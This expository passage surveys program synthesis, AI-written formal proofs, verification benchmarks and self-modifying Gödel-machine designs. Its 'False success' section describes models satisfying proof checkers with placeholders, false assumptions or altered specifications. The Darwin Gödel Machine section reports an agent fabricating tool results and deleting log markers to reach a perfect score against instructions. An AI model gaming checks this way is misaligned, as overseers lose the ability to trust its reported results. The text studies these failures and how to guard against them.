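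A different proof gives a different program. The most obvious induction goes from n − 1 to n, because if s is the root of n − 1, then the root of n is s or s + 1. This proof gives a program that makes n recursive calls, which is even slower than the counting program. Induction on the gap between two bounds gives the bisecting program. For n = 10¹², the recursive program needs a trillion rounds, the bisecting program needs 40, and the program above needs 20.

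Cordell Green showed in 1969 how to extract programs from resolution proofs. The prover assumes that no acceptable output exists and looks for a contradiction, while recording what it substitutes for the output. The final recorded expression is the program. In 1980, Zohar Manna and Richard Waldinger described a system that combines resolution with an induction rule, so that its proofs can produce recursive programs. They later found that bisection for square roots was surprisingly easy to derive this way.

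The proof has to be constructive, so it can split into the cases "P" and "not P" only if a machine can test which one holds. Without this restriction, we could prove that the halting specification always has an acceptable output, and then extract a program that solves the halting problem.

Deductive synthesis is faster than blind search because the machine considers only valid inferences that bear on the goal and never writes down meaningless texts. But many inferences are usually available at each step, so the number of possible proofs still grows exponentially with their length. In the example, the solution depends mainly on the idea of going from n/4 to n, and nothing in the specification suggests it.

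### Filling in a template

Another way to use structure is to have a person write most of the program and leave gaps for the machine to fill. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced a method for this in 2006, now known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. Here is a template for the integer square root, in which A, B and C can each be 0, 1, 2 or 3:

```
low := 0;  high := n + A
while high > low + B:
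    mid := (low + high) / 2, rounded down
    if mid² ≤ n then low := mid else high := mid
output low + C
```

The method alternates between two tasks. A proposer finds values for the gaps that give the right output on a short list of test inputs. A verifier then looks for any input on which the completed program fails, and adds it to the list. If the proposer tries the 64 combinations in order, the run goes as follows:

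1. The list is empty, so the proposer starts with A = B = C = 0. For n = 1, this program loops forever, and the verifier adds 1 to the list.
2. The first combination that works for n = 1 is A = 0, B = 1, C = 1. For n = 0 it outputs 1, so the verifier adds 0 to the list.
3. The first combination that works for both inputs is A = 1, B = 1, C = 0. This is the bisecting program, and the verifier finds no input on which it fails.

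The two test inputs exclude 60 of the 64 combinations. One of the 60 is A = 0, B = 1, C = 0, the faulty bisecting program from earlier, which fails only for n = 1. The verifier can catch such rare errors because it searches for inputs that cause failures.

The verifier needs a proof to confirm that the last program is correct for every n. Some tools instead check all inputs up to a certain size. Others leave gaps in the template for the invariant and pass the resulting formulas to an automatic prover.

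The template allows only finitely many programs, so the method always halts if every check finishes. It can therefore report that no program of this form meets the specification, which the basic search can't do. A larger template with thirty gaps and four options for each allows about 10¹⁸ programs, so practical tools use a satisfiability solver to choose the values instead of trying them in order. The search in the example was small because the person who wrote the template had already thought of bisection.

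### Reusing earlier solutions

Universal search starts from scratch on every new problem. Schmidhuber designed the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, to work through a sequence of tasks and use earlier solutions in later ones. For each new task it does the following:

1. It stores the program that solved the previous task where later programs can't overwrite it. They can still call it, or copy it and edit the copy.
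2. It spends half of its time on programs that continue the most recent successful one, and the other half on new programs.
3. Within each half, it gives each program time in proportion to its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its instructions.
4. It runs each program while still generating it, and lets the program change the probabilities of the instructions that come next.

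The fourth rule means that a program can influence how the search continues.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves n disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is more than a billion for 30 disks. But a short recursive program generates all these moves. It moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the third peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it.

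With about 70 instructions available, OOPS didn't get beyond three disks of the Tower of Hanoi in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then had it start with easier tasks, writing k ones followed by k twos for each k up to 30. In about a third of a day it found a short recursive program that worked for every k it was given. It then found a general solution to the Hanoi tasks within another two or three days. All 60 tasks took four days, in which OOPS tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

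The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of all the instructions in the earlier program for ones and twos, including those for defining a procedure and making it call itself. With this change, the whole program has a probability of 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹, whereas the last seven instructions, which solve the puzzle, would otherwise have had a probability of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. Schmidhuber concluded that the earlier task had made the search about 1,000 times faster, and that without it the search would have taken several years.

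He calculated this factor instead of measuring it, and the experiment depended heavily on his own choices. He had raised the probabilities of instructions he expected to be useful and picked the first set of tasks hoping they would teach the system recursion. He calculated that a language with only the seven necessary instructions would have given the solution a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, about 13,000 times higher than its probability after training. A well-chosen language would therefore have helped more than the earlier task did. Reuse didn't always help, either, as the solutions OOPS had already found for smaller k didn't help it find the general program for ones and twos.

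OOPS tests programs by running them, so it showed that the Hanoi program works for up to 30 disks but didn't prove that the program works for every number of disks. A proof search can also reuse earlier results by storing the lemmas it has proved.

### The arithmetic of guidance

Suppose a proof has 200 steps and the machine can choose among 1,000 options at each step. There are 1,000²⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰ possible sequences for a blind search to try. If a guide picks the right option with probability p at each step, it completes the proof with probability p²⁰⁰ and needs 1/p²⁰⁰ attempts on average.

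| Probability of the right step | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (random choice) | 10⁶⁰⁰ |
| 0.5 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| 0.9 | 1.4 billion |
| 0.95 | 29,000 |
| 0.99 | 7 |

A choice among 1,000 options takes about 10 bits, so the proof's 200 choices take about 2,000 bits. Blind search would exhaust Lloyd's estimate of the whole universe's computing capacity at only 375 bits. A guide that is right with probability 0.9 at each choice makes the proof about as easy to find as a 30-bit text would be by blind search.

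The calculation assumes that each step has exactly one right option, that the guide is equally reliable at every step, and that its errors are independent. Real proofs usually have more than one way forward, which makes the search easier. But real guides tend to fail at particular steps, such as those that need an unusual invariant. Suppose a guide is right with probability 0.99 at 199 steps and one in a million at the remaining step. Its average is still 0.985. A guide that was right with probability 0.985 at every step would need about 21 attempts, but the guide with one very weak step would need about 7.4 million.

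The calculation also assumes that the machine starts over after every failed attempt. If it could detect each mistake immediately, it would only have to repeat the last step. A guide with p = 0.9 would then need about 222 proposals for the whole proof, and even random choice would need only about 200,000. However, a proof checker only checks whether each step is valid. A valid step may still lead to a dead end, which the machine may not detect until many steps later. Backtracking therefore saves the most work when dead ends show up early.

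If we divide the proof into 20 lemmas of 10 steps each, the machine can prove, check and store them one at a time. With a probability p = 0.9 of choosing each step correctly, each lemma takes about three attempts, so the whole proof takes about 57 short attempts instead of 1.4 billion long ones. With blind search, there would still be 10³⁰ sequences to search for each lemma. The saving depends on having the right lemmas, and finding those may be the hardest part.

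Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the largest example so far, in which dozens of agents running on one of the company's language models wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents used a shared graph of theorem statements to decide what to prove next and to find results they could reuse. Their earlier attempts had failed because they lost track of the project. They also had a published proof to follow, so they didn't have to discover its main lemmas.

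### A model proposes and a checker decides

Language models can now write both the program and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, used a simple loop for this:

```
request := "write a program and a proof that it meets S"
repeat at most k times:
    text := the model's response to the request
    if text contains no forbidden shortcut and the proof checker accepts it:
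        output text and stop
    request := "correct these errors", with the text and the error messages
report failure
```

For most problems, k was 5. More recent systems let the model run the checker at any point, search for existing lemmas and work on several files.

This method keeps the most important property of the basic search. If the axioms and the checker are sound, any program the method returns meets the specification, however unreliable the model is, because the check doesn't depend on where the proof came from.

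But the method is no longer guaranteed to find a provably correct program when one exists. Failure after k attempts doesn't show that there is none, and nobody can calculate in advance how many attempts a problem will need. Running the basic search alongside the model, with half of the computing time, would restore the guarantee but make no practical difference, since the basic search would almost never finish first.

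As with the basic search, the program may also be slow unless the specification includes a time bound.

The checker can also help train the model. AlphaProof, which Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in November 2025, learned by trying to prove many statements in Lean and reinforcing the steps that led to accepted proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, after people translated them into Lean. This tested only theorem proving, not program writing.

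*We have proof automation now* (ImperialViolet, 2026) describes how a programmer wrote a decompressor in Lean. He wanted to prove four properties of every decoding table it could build, including that the table has the right size and that each state leads only to valid states. Several language models could do this in about 20 minutes, though they had to change his code first because he had written it in a style that makes proofs harder.

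### False success

A model told to satisfy a checker may find a way to do so without proving anything. The simplest way in Lean is to write `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning but otherwise treats the statement as proved. In Dafny and Verus, two other systems for verified programming, `assume(false)` has a similar effect because it makes the verifier assume a contradiction, from which everything else follows.

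A model can also add an axiom that states what it should have proved, or change the specification to one that every program meets. Bursuc and colleagues therefore rejected answers with known shortcuts and stopped the models from editing the specifications. They also thought a model might open a comment in one part of a file and close it in another, so that the checker would ignore the specification in between, but this didn't happen.

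Some tricks are harder to notice. In Lean, a programmer can attach separate code to a definition, and the computer then runs that code instead of the definition. A proof about the definition does not cover that code. *Vero*, a benchmark for verified software (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), screened for this with fixed rules and a language model. It also copied only the permitted parts of each answer into a clean version of the project, and rejected proofs that used any axiom outside an approved list. For 14% of the specifications that the best system had not proved by the end, the grader had rejected its answer as cheating.

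These precautions take much less work than finding a proof. Anthropic reports that the proof of Fermat's last theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a separate program compared the theorem's statement with the one in Lean's mathematical library.

The checker may also contain errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, and that people have written versions of its core checker in several programming languages, which makes them unlikely to share a bug. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean community ran several independent checkers on an exported copy of that proof, which could not execute any malicious code in the original files.

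For ordinary software, a proof's value also depends on the translation into the formal system. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translated cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and had AI systems prove it correct there. The Lean checker can confirm that those proofs are valid, but they apply to the original code only if the translation was faithful.

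### Benchmark results

Most of the recent benchmarks use Lean, Dafny or Verus. Dafny is a programming language whose verifier, much like Why3, turns specifications and invariants into formulas for an automatic prover. Verus does the same for Rust programs. In Lean, the author usually has to supply the proof steps. Accordingly, *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms in all three systems, describes the difficulty as a syntax barrier in Dafny and Verus and a search barrier in Lean.

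Two Lean benchmarks appeared in May 2025. *VERINA* (2025) has 189 problems. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 161, and requires the model to turn an English description into a specification, prove that it is equivalent to a hidden one, and then write a program with a proof. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues published 12,504 specifications and tested nine models on those that passed their quality checks. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested newer models on CLEVER in May 2026.

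| Benchmark | Task | Problems | Specification supplied? | Success rate and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proofs for existing Dafny programs | 782 | Yes | 68% in June 2024, 89% in September 2025 |
| Vericoding, Dafny | Programs and proofs | 2,334 | Yes | 82% in September 2025 |
| Vericoding, Verus | Programs and proofs | 2,166 | Yes | 44% in September 2025 |
| Vericoding, Lean | Programs and proofs | 2,361 | Yes | 27% in September 2025 |
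| VERINA | Programs and proofs in Lean | 189 | Yes, in this test | 25% in September 2025 |
| CLEVER | Specifications, programs and proofs in Lean | 161 | No | 1 problem in May 2025, 59 (37%) in May 2026 |
| Vero | Programs and proofs for whole Lean projects | 43 | Yes | 27 projects (63%) in August 2026 |

The vericoding and VERINA figures count a problem as solved if at least one of the nine models solved it. The best single models reached 68% in Dafny, 31% in Verus and 18% in Lean. Many of the problems are translations of one another, so the gap probably comes mostly from the languages themselves and the models' experience with them. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics, and that Verus is harder than Dafny partly because its programs use fixed-size numbers that can overflow.

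The scores have risen quickly since then. In September 2025, at least one of the nine models solved 8% of the CLEVER problems when given the specification. In May 2026, Sosso and colleagues reported that a single system based on GPT-5.4 solved 105 of the 161, or 65%. Some of the improvement may come from better tools, because the newer system could use Lean and search its library throughout, while the older models got only a few rounds of error messages.

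Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of CLEVER's 161 reference specifications, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. Sosso's team also tested systems by letting each write its own specification, leaving out four impossible problems. The best system solved 151 of the remaining 157, or 96%. This test was less strict than the official one, because the systems themselves judged whether their specifications matched the English descriptions.

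Logical Intelligence (2026), a company that sells a system for writing proofs, announced in May 2026 that it had reached 100% on VERINA. It also claimed 94% on VeriSoftBench, a set of 500 proof tasks from existing Lean projects. Both figures are the company's own, though it says VERINA's creators confirmed the first. It doesn't specify which of VERINA's tasks that figure covers.

Short problems like those in CLEVER and VERINA have thus become much easier. Vero tests systems on larger ones. Its 43 projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, and each system had 90 minutes per project. The best system, based on GPT-5.5, completed 27 projects. One based on Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8, though it was often still writing proofs when time ran out.

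GPT-5.5 proved 87% of the individual specifications. If its failures had been independent, it would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of completing a project with the average 63 specifications. It did far better because its failures were concentrated in certain projects. Several specifications in these projects typically depended on the same few invariants, which the model never found, so more attempts at the separate proofs would probably not have helped much.

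Reuse was also important. In 80 of the 82 projects completed across all the systems and both versions of the test, at least two specifications relied on the same lemma. Specifications that needed a long chain of lemmas were harder. The other systems proved about 84% of the specifications for which GPT-5.5 needed no extra lemma, but only 51% of those for which it needed a chain of four or more.

The systems could also choose which program to write. Ye and colleagues found that in five cases one system had replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one, and then proved all 250 specifications. With the original algorithms, the same systems proved only 201. We would expect blind search to favor slow programs with easy proofs in the same way.

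### Whole verified systems

The 2009 proof for seL4 took about 20 person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2026, several people reported verifying substantial pieces of software with AI agents in days or weeks.

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, March 2026) described a small programming language that ten agents had built over a weekend. The agents had proved 52 theorems about it with no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and de Moura hadn't edited any of the code. A June presentation (Lean, 2026) reported that an AI system had converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data always returns the original. A program that left all data uncompressed could satisfy that theorem too, but the converted version also passed zlib's test suite.

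*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (July 2026) reported that an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 had proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries. People had already chosen and stated these lemmas, which removed much of the search. Iris's human-written proofs are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

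Hickey (2026) describes a more ambitious project in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*. In five weeks, he directed a small group of agents that built and verified a chain of components, from application code through a compiler to the design of a processor. Nobody reviewed the proofs, and Hickey concentrated on the designs and the statements of the theorems. This is one person's account of his own project, and like the other reports it doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

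The closest comparison with seL4 is xv6, a small operating system for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof about its kernel, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq (formerly Coq), or about 240 for each line of code, compared with 27 for seL4 in 2009. Some of the difference is because the xv6 proof also covers the compiled instructions, and agents have less reason than people to keep their proofs short.

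xv6 is an existing kernel that its programmers hadn't designed for verification. The agents wrote the proofs, while the researchers worked out the overall plan and were closely involved in designing the intermediate specifications. In total, the researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper.

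## The Gödel machine: a search that may rewrite itself, and its descendants that test instead of prove

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms never change while they run. Hutter's always goes through texts in the same order and divides its time in the same proportions, so its hidden constants never shrink. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs. It makes a change once it has proved that the change is worthwhile.

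### The design

A Gödel machine has a single life of T time steps, during which it receives inputs from an environment and sends outputs back. Some inputs count as rewards. Instead of meeting a specification, the machine tries to maximize its utility, which at time t is usually the total reward it can expect during the rest of its life:

u = expected value of r(t) + r(t + 1) + ... + r(T)

Many ordinary problems fit this form. For example, to get the machine to settle Goldbach's conjecture quickly, we can give it a single reward of 1/t for a verified proof or disproof at time t. A slow search lowers this reward, so the utility includes the search time that asymptotic statements leave out.

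The initial software has two parts, which run side by side. The problem solver chooses the outputs and can be any existing method, such as a standard learning algorithm or one of Hutter's. The proof searcher looks for a program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, together with a proof that running it would be useful. Switchprog can overwrite any of the software.

To prove anything of this kind, the searcher needs axioms about the machine and its surroundings:

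- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One of them might state that the instruction counter goes up by 1 unless the program jumps.
- Reward and utility axioms define which inputs count as rewards, what each instruction costs, and how these add up to u.
- Environment axioms contain whatever people know about how the environment reacts. This may be very little, for example only that it follows some computable probability distribution.
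- Initial-state axioms describe the contents of the memory at the start, including all of the software.
- The rest are standard axioms for arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols.

The initial-state axioms describe software that contains the axioms themselves. Schmidhuber points out that this apparent circularity is not a problem, because a program can include a subroutine that prints the program's whole text.

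The searcher can extend a proof only with a few built-in instructions, which keeps invalid lines out of the proof. One instruction adds an axiom, and another applies an inference rule to earlier lines. A third turns something the machine has just read in its own memory into a theorem, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at time 7,775,555", so the searcher doesn't have to derive facts it can read directly.

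A further instruction checks whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which has the form

u(if the machine runs switchprog at time t₁) > u(if it carries on as before)

Carrying on includes searching for other rewrites. If the check succeeds before t₁, the machine waits until t₁ and then transfers control to switchprog. The theorem has to specify a future time because the check takes time.

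The proof only has to establish which utility is larger, not the size of either, and it covers only the machine's remaining life. Hutter's algorithm, by contrast, looks for programs it can prove correct on every input, even if the user is interested in only one.

Some rewrites are small. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying. Others are drastic. A machine with a 100-year life might prove that it should spend ten years building faster hardware. It can even replace its utility function if the replacement brings more utility according to the old one. If the best way to earn rewards is to repeat one simple action as fast as possible, the machine may delete its own proof searcher.

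### What "globally optimal" means here

A program that accepts any improvement could get stuck with a mediocre one and miss a better one. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem addresses this problem by showing that, if the formal system is consistent, then whenever the machine rewrites itself, running the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one later.

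The proof is short. The utility of continuing to search already includes the benefits of other rewrites the machine may find. If the machine were about to find a much better rewrite, continuing would have the higher utility, so the target theorem would be false and the machine could not prove it.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and its current solver earns a reward of 1 per step. It is evaluating program A, which earns 2 per step but ends the search, so switching to A would earn 2,000. Another program, B, earns 5 per step.

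- If the searcher would find B after another 100 steps, carrying on brings 100 + 900 × 5 = 4,600. The target theorem for A is false, and the machine doesn't switch to A.
- If the searcher would find B only after another 900 steps, carrying on brings 900 + 100 × 5 = 1,400. Now the target theorem for A is true. If the machine proves it, it switches to A and never finds B.

In the second case, the switch to A counts as globally optimal even though installing B immediately would have brought 5,000. This is because the theorem compares a rewrite only with what the current searcher would find, and how quickly it would find it. If the searcher is too slow to find anything else, every improvement on the initial solver counts as "globally optimal".

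The result also depends on the axioms. Suppose they state that a lever will always give a reward, when it actually stops after ten pulls. The machine may then prove that it should abandon everything else and pull the lever. Such axioms can be consistent, so the theorem's assumption of consistency is not enough to protect a real machine, whose axioms would also have to be true.

The theorem also doesn't promise that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and that for some environments and utility functions it can never prove a target theorem. He thinks this shouldn't worry us, because if a rewrite has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". But people adopt many useful changes to software after testing them, without a proof.

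Schmidhuber defines utility over the rest of the machine's life, so a proof that a rewrite is useful must already account for every later rewrite it leads to, including any that would undo its benefits. This makes the guarantee stronger but harder to prove, since the proof may have to cover what a new proof searcher will go on to prove.

### The initial searcher

Schmidhuber's initial searcher applies universal search to proof techniques, which are programs that write proofs, instead of listing proofs in order of length. It can therefore find a very long proof early if a short technique writes it, for example by applying the same inference 10,000 times in a loop.

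Each proof technique w has an initial probability P(w), which replaces the share 2^(−l(p)) used in the phased version of universal search. If the language has K instructions and w consists of l of them, P(w) can be K^(−l). When a technique proves a target theorem within its time limit, the machine runs switchprog. Otherwise it undoes the technique's changes to the temporary memory and tries the next one.

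Suppose that some technique w proves target theorems of difficulty k in at most f(k) steps. The searcher then needs

O(f(k)/P(w))

steps. This is Levin's bound with 1/P(w) in place of 2^l(p). Schmidhuber also writes it as O(f(k)), which moves 1/P(w) into the hidden constant.

The bound holds only if the proof technique w works equally well whenever it runs. It may not, because a proof technique can read the machine's memory and inputs, and so may produce different proofs at different times.

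### The first proof at the old speed

A Gödel machine can remove its hidden constants by replacing its slow proof searcher, but that slow searcher must first find a proof that the replacement is useful.

Suppose the easiest technique for the first proof has probability 2^(−100) and runs for 10⁴ steps. The search then takes about 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴, or 10³⁴, steps. In a language with 64 instructions, such a technique is only about 17 instructions long, compared with ten for the program OOPS used to solve the Towers of Hanoi.

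| Probability of the proof technique | Steps to the first proof | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(−40) | 10¹⁶ | 0.01 seconds |
| 2^(−60) | 10²² | 3 hours |
| 2^(−80) | 10²⁸ | 380 years |
| 2^(−100) | 10³⁴ | 400 million years |

The first rewrite may greatly speed up the search for later ones. If it raises the probability of the next technique from 2^(−100) to 2^(−50), finding the second proof takes 11 seconds instead of another 400 million years. But the first proof still takes just as long to find. A machine whose lifetime ends before it finds that proof only runs its initial solver, which gets less computing time than it would have had alone.

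Schmidhuber replies that some useful rewrites have short proofs. In one example, the initial solver is AIXItl, Hutter's design for a general agent, which needs an extremely long set-up phase before it acts. The environment gives a reward for each press of a lever. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that it is better to stop the set-up and start pressing. In another example, the machine finds a way to double the speed of a subroutine in its proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that the change is worthwhile, because installing the faster version takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime.

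These examples show that target theorems are sometimes within reach. The machine could avoid the long wait if each easy rewrite made the next one easier to find. For example, a first technique with probability 2^(−40) might raise the probability of a second one from 2^(−80) to 2^(−40). Finding both would then take about 0.02 seconds, whereas finding the second alone would take 380 years.

But Schmidhuber doesn't show that a realistic machine would have such a sequence. The lever example works because the initial solver is useless for longer than the machine will run, and a person could fix that by choosing another solver. Doubling the whole searcher's speed reduces the problem by only one bit, so getting from the last row of the table to the row for 2^(−60) would take forty doublings, each with its own proof. The proofs would also be about real machine code, and the proof for seL4 needed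 27 lines for every line of C.

Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems people should add as axioms, so that the machine doesn't have to prove them from scratch. He also notes that the optimality theorem holds for any initial proof searcher, so today one could start with a language model that already writes proofs well. This might make the first proof feasible, but people would then have done much of the work that the machine was supposed to do by itself.

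### Attempts to build one

*A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) addressed how to build the machine, and the two published a further paper on it in 2012. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an October 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Steunebrink called the construction of an actual Gödel machine "ongoing work", on which he was collaborating with the institute.

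Steunebrink explained that programmers once wrote self-modifying code to save memory, which was expensive. They have mostly given it up because it causes errors, and modern programming languages hide the machine's internal workings from the programmer. A Gödel machine needs those workings exposed, since its axioms have to describe them exactly. Steunebrink was hopeful because automated reasoning was maturing, so the machine itself might reason about when and how to modify itself.

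According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible implementation of the Gödel machine "remained elusive" until powerful agents based on language models arrived. Those agents rewrite their own code, but they don't implement Schmidhuber's original design, because they test their changes instead of proving them useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, argue that in practice nobody can usually prove whether a change to an AI system is beneficial. A new testing tool, for instance, may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how each agent's language model was trained. Their system instead makes each change and measures the result.

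It starts with a single coding agent, a Python program that gives tasks to a language model and lets it use two tools. One runs commands, and the other views and overwrites files. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. This agent goes through the records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and edits its own code to produce a new agent.
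3. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it gets more, up to 200 for the strongest agents.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix problems in existing Python projects, the initial agent solved 20.0% of the tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the success rate rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

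Many of the improvements were things a human programmer might have added. The agents learned to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. These changes also helped other language models. Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet also improved, solving 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in the initial agent and 59.5% in the finished one.

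Two comparisons suggest that both self-modification and the archive mattered. When the initial agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off. When the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, it made very little progress on SWE-bench. Two ancestors of the best agent had scored lower than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

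The run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, or roughly eight hours per agent with two running at a time, and cost a significant amount in language model fees. That is a lot of time and money for a benchmark result, but two weeks is trivial compared with the wait for the first proof in the example above. The time a test takes depends on how long the tasks take, not on the length of the shortest proof.

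The Darwin Gödel Machine gives up any guarantee that a change is an improvement, and nothing limits how often it keeps a harmful one. Its scores are also noisy. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. We should expect a drop like this, because luck probably accounts for part of the highest score among many agents.

A more serious failure occurred in a separate run. The language model sometimes wrote out the results of a tool it had never used, and Zhang and colleagues gave the system the goal of preventing this. The agent's code put markers in the log whenever it really used a tool. If those markers appeared in the model's text, the scoring program counted the result as invented. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers from the log, although it had been instructed not to change them. The scoring program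 could then no longer detect invented results, but the underlying problem remained. The agents couldn't see the scoring program in this run, and Zhang and colleagues found that such cheating was more common when they could.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent's own score isn't necessarily a good guide to how much its descendants will improve. Suppose agent A solves 45% of the tasks and its descendants average 40%, while agent B solves 40% and its descendants average 50%. B is probably the better one to modify further.

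The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others presented in October 2025, takes this into account. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the machine judges an agent by its clade, a biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The measure, called clade-level metaproductivity, combines the descendants' performance.

This brings back part of the original idea, since the value of a rewrite in Schmidhuber's target theorem also depends on everything it leads to. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem from the work on the Huxley-Gödel Machine that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew each agent's true metaproductivity could simulate a Gödel machine. But true metaproductivity depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real system has to estimate it from those it has already produced, and the theorem doesn't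 cover errors in the estimate. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore gives up the same guarantee as the Darwin version. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) is another system for evolving coding agents.

### Statistical tests in place of proofs

A self-modifying system can keep a weaker guarantee by accepting a small, known risk of error. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) describe a system that installs a change only if a statistical test shows an improvement. The system uses preliminary results to choose a candidate, freezes it, and then compares it with the current version on newly drawn tasks.

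A system that makes many attempts will eventually accept a bad change by chance if every test has the same error rate. Wu and colleagues therefore divide a fixed error budget δ among all the attempts. One possible rule gives attempt number k the share

δ/(k(k + 1))

With δ = 5%, the first attempt may have an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Over infinitely many attempts, these allowed error rates add up to 5%. The probability of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities, so the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is at most 5%.

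One of their tests works like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, rises by half after each task that only the candidate solves, and falls by half after each task that only the current version solves. If the candidate isn't better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The stake has to reach 40 at the first attempt, which takes ten successes for the candidate with no failures, and 2,200 at the tenth, which takes nineteen.

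This guarantee is weaker than Schmidhuber's. It allows a small probability of error, and it covers only the score that people have chosen to measure. It compares the new version only with the old one, not with what the system might have found by continuing to search. It also doesn't rule out rare catastrophic failures, since a version can have these and still score better on average.

Gathering the evidence can take many tasks. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a simple test, which implies that about 2,400 tasks are enough to detect an improvement of 10 percentage points at the first attempt with 90% probability. An improvement of 1 point takes about 236,000. Better tests need fewer tasks, but the Darwin Gödel Machine used at most 200 for any agent during its search on SWE-bench.

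Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which a program adjusted the settings of a method for numerical integration. When the program relied on a quick preliminary check, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With the statistical test and shared budget, none did. The final success rate rose slightly, from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this approach needed nearly nine times as many comparisons.

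The shared budget may have contributed little. Testing each change separately at the 5% level also led to no errors in this simulation and used fewer resources. In four other simulated settings, the shared budget reduced errors but led to worse final results, because it also rejected useful changes. Most of the errors it prevented would have been accepting changes that made no difference.

Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The method accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points, then rejected a second change that had looked slightly better in preliminary tests. Two decisions are too few to show how often the method would go wrong over a long run. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they no longer count some of their earlier examples as certified improvements, because the published graphs don't support that description.

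Such a system may also stop accepting changes. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed limit, the expected number of changes the system ever accepts is finite. The required evidence keeps growing, and eventually even an excellent candidate can't provide enough.

### Tolerating some bad changes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) found in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* that this strictness is a problem in practice. They tested several acceptance rules on agents that modify their own prompts, memory and workflow while the language model stays the same. The tasks were programming problems and questions about texts. They ran each rule five times, for 30 rounds per run, on every combination of two language models and three benchmarks. One version of Wu and colleagues' method never accepted a change, and another accepted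 only three across all its runs.

Gao and colleagues' own method, TRUST, limits the proportion of accepted changes that are seriously harmful, rather than the probability of accepting even one such change. Each accepted change makes the next test somewhat easier to pass, because one more error would be a smaller proportion of the total. A language model also allocates part of the error budget to each proposal. A poor allocation may waste some of the budget, but it doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

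The following averages over the six settings include PACE, a method that tests each change separately without a shared budget.

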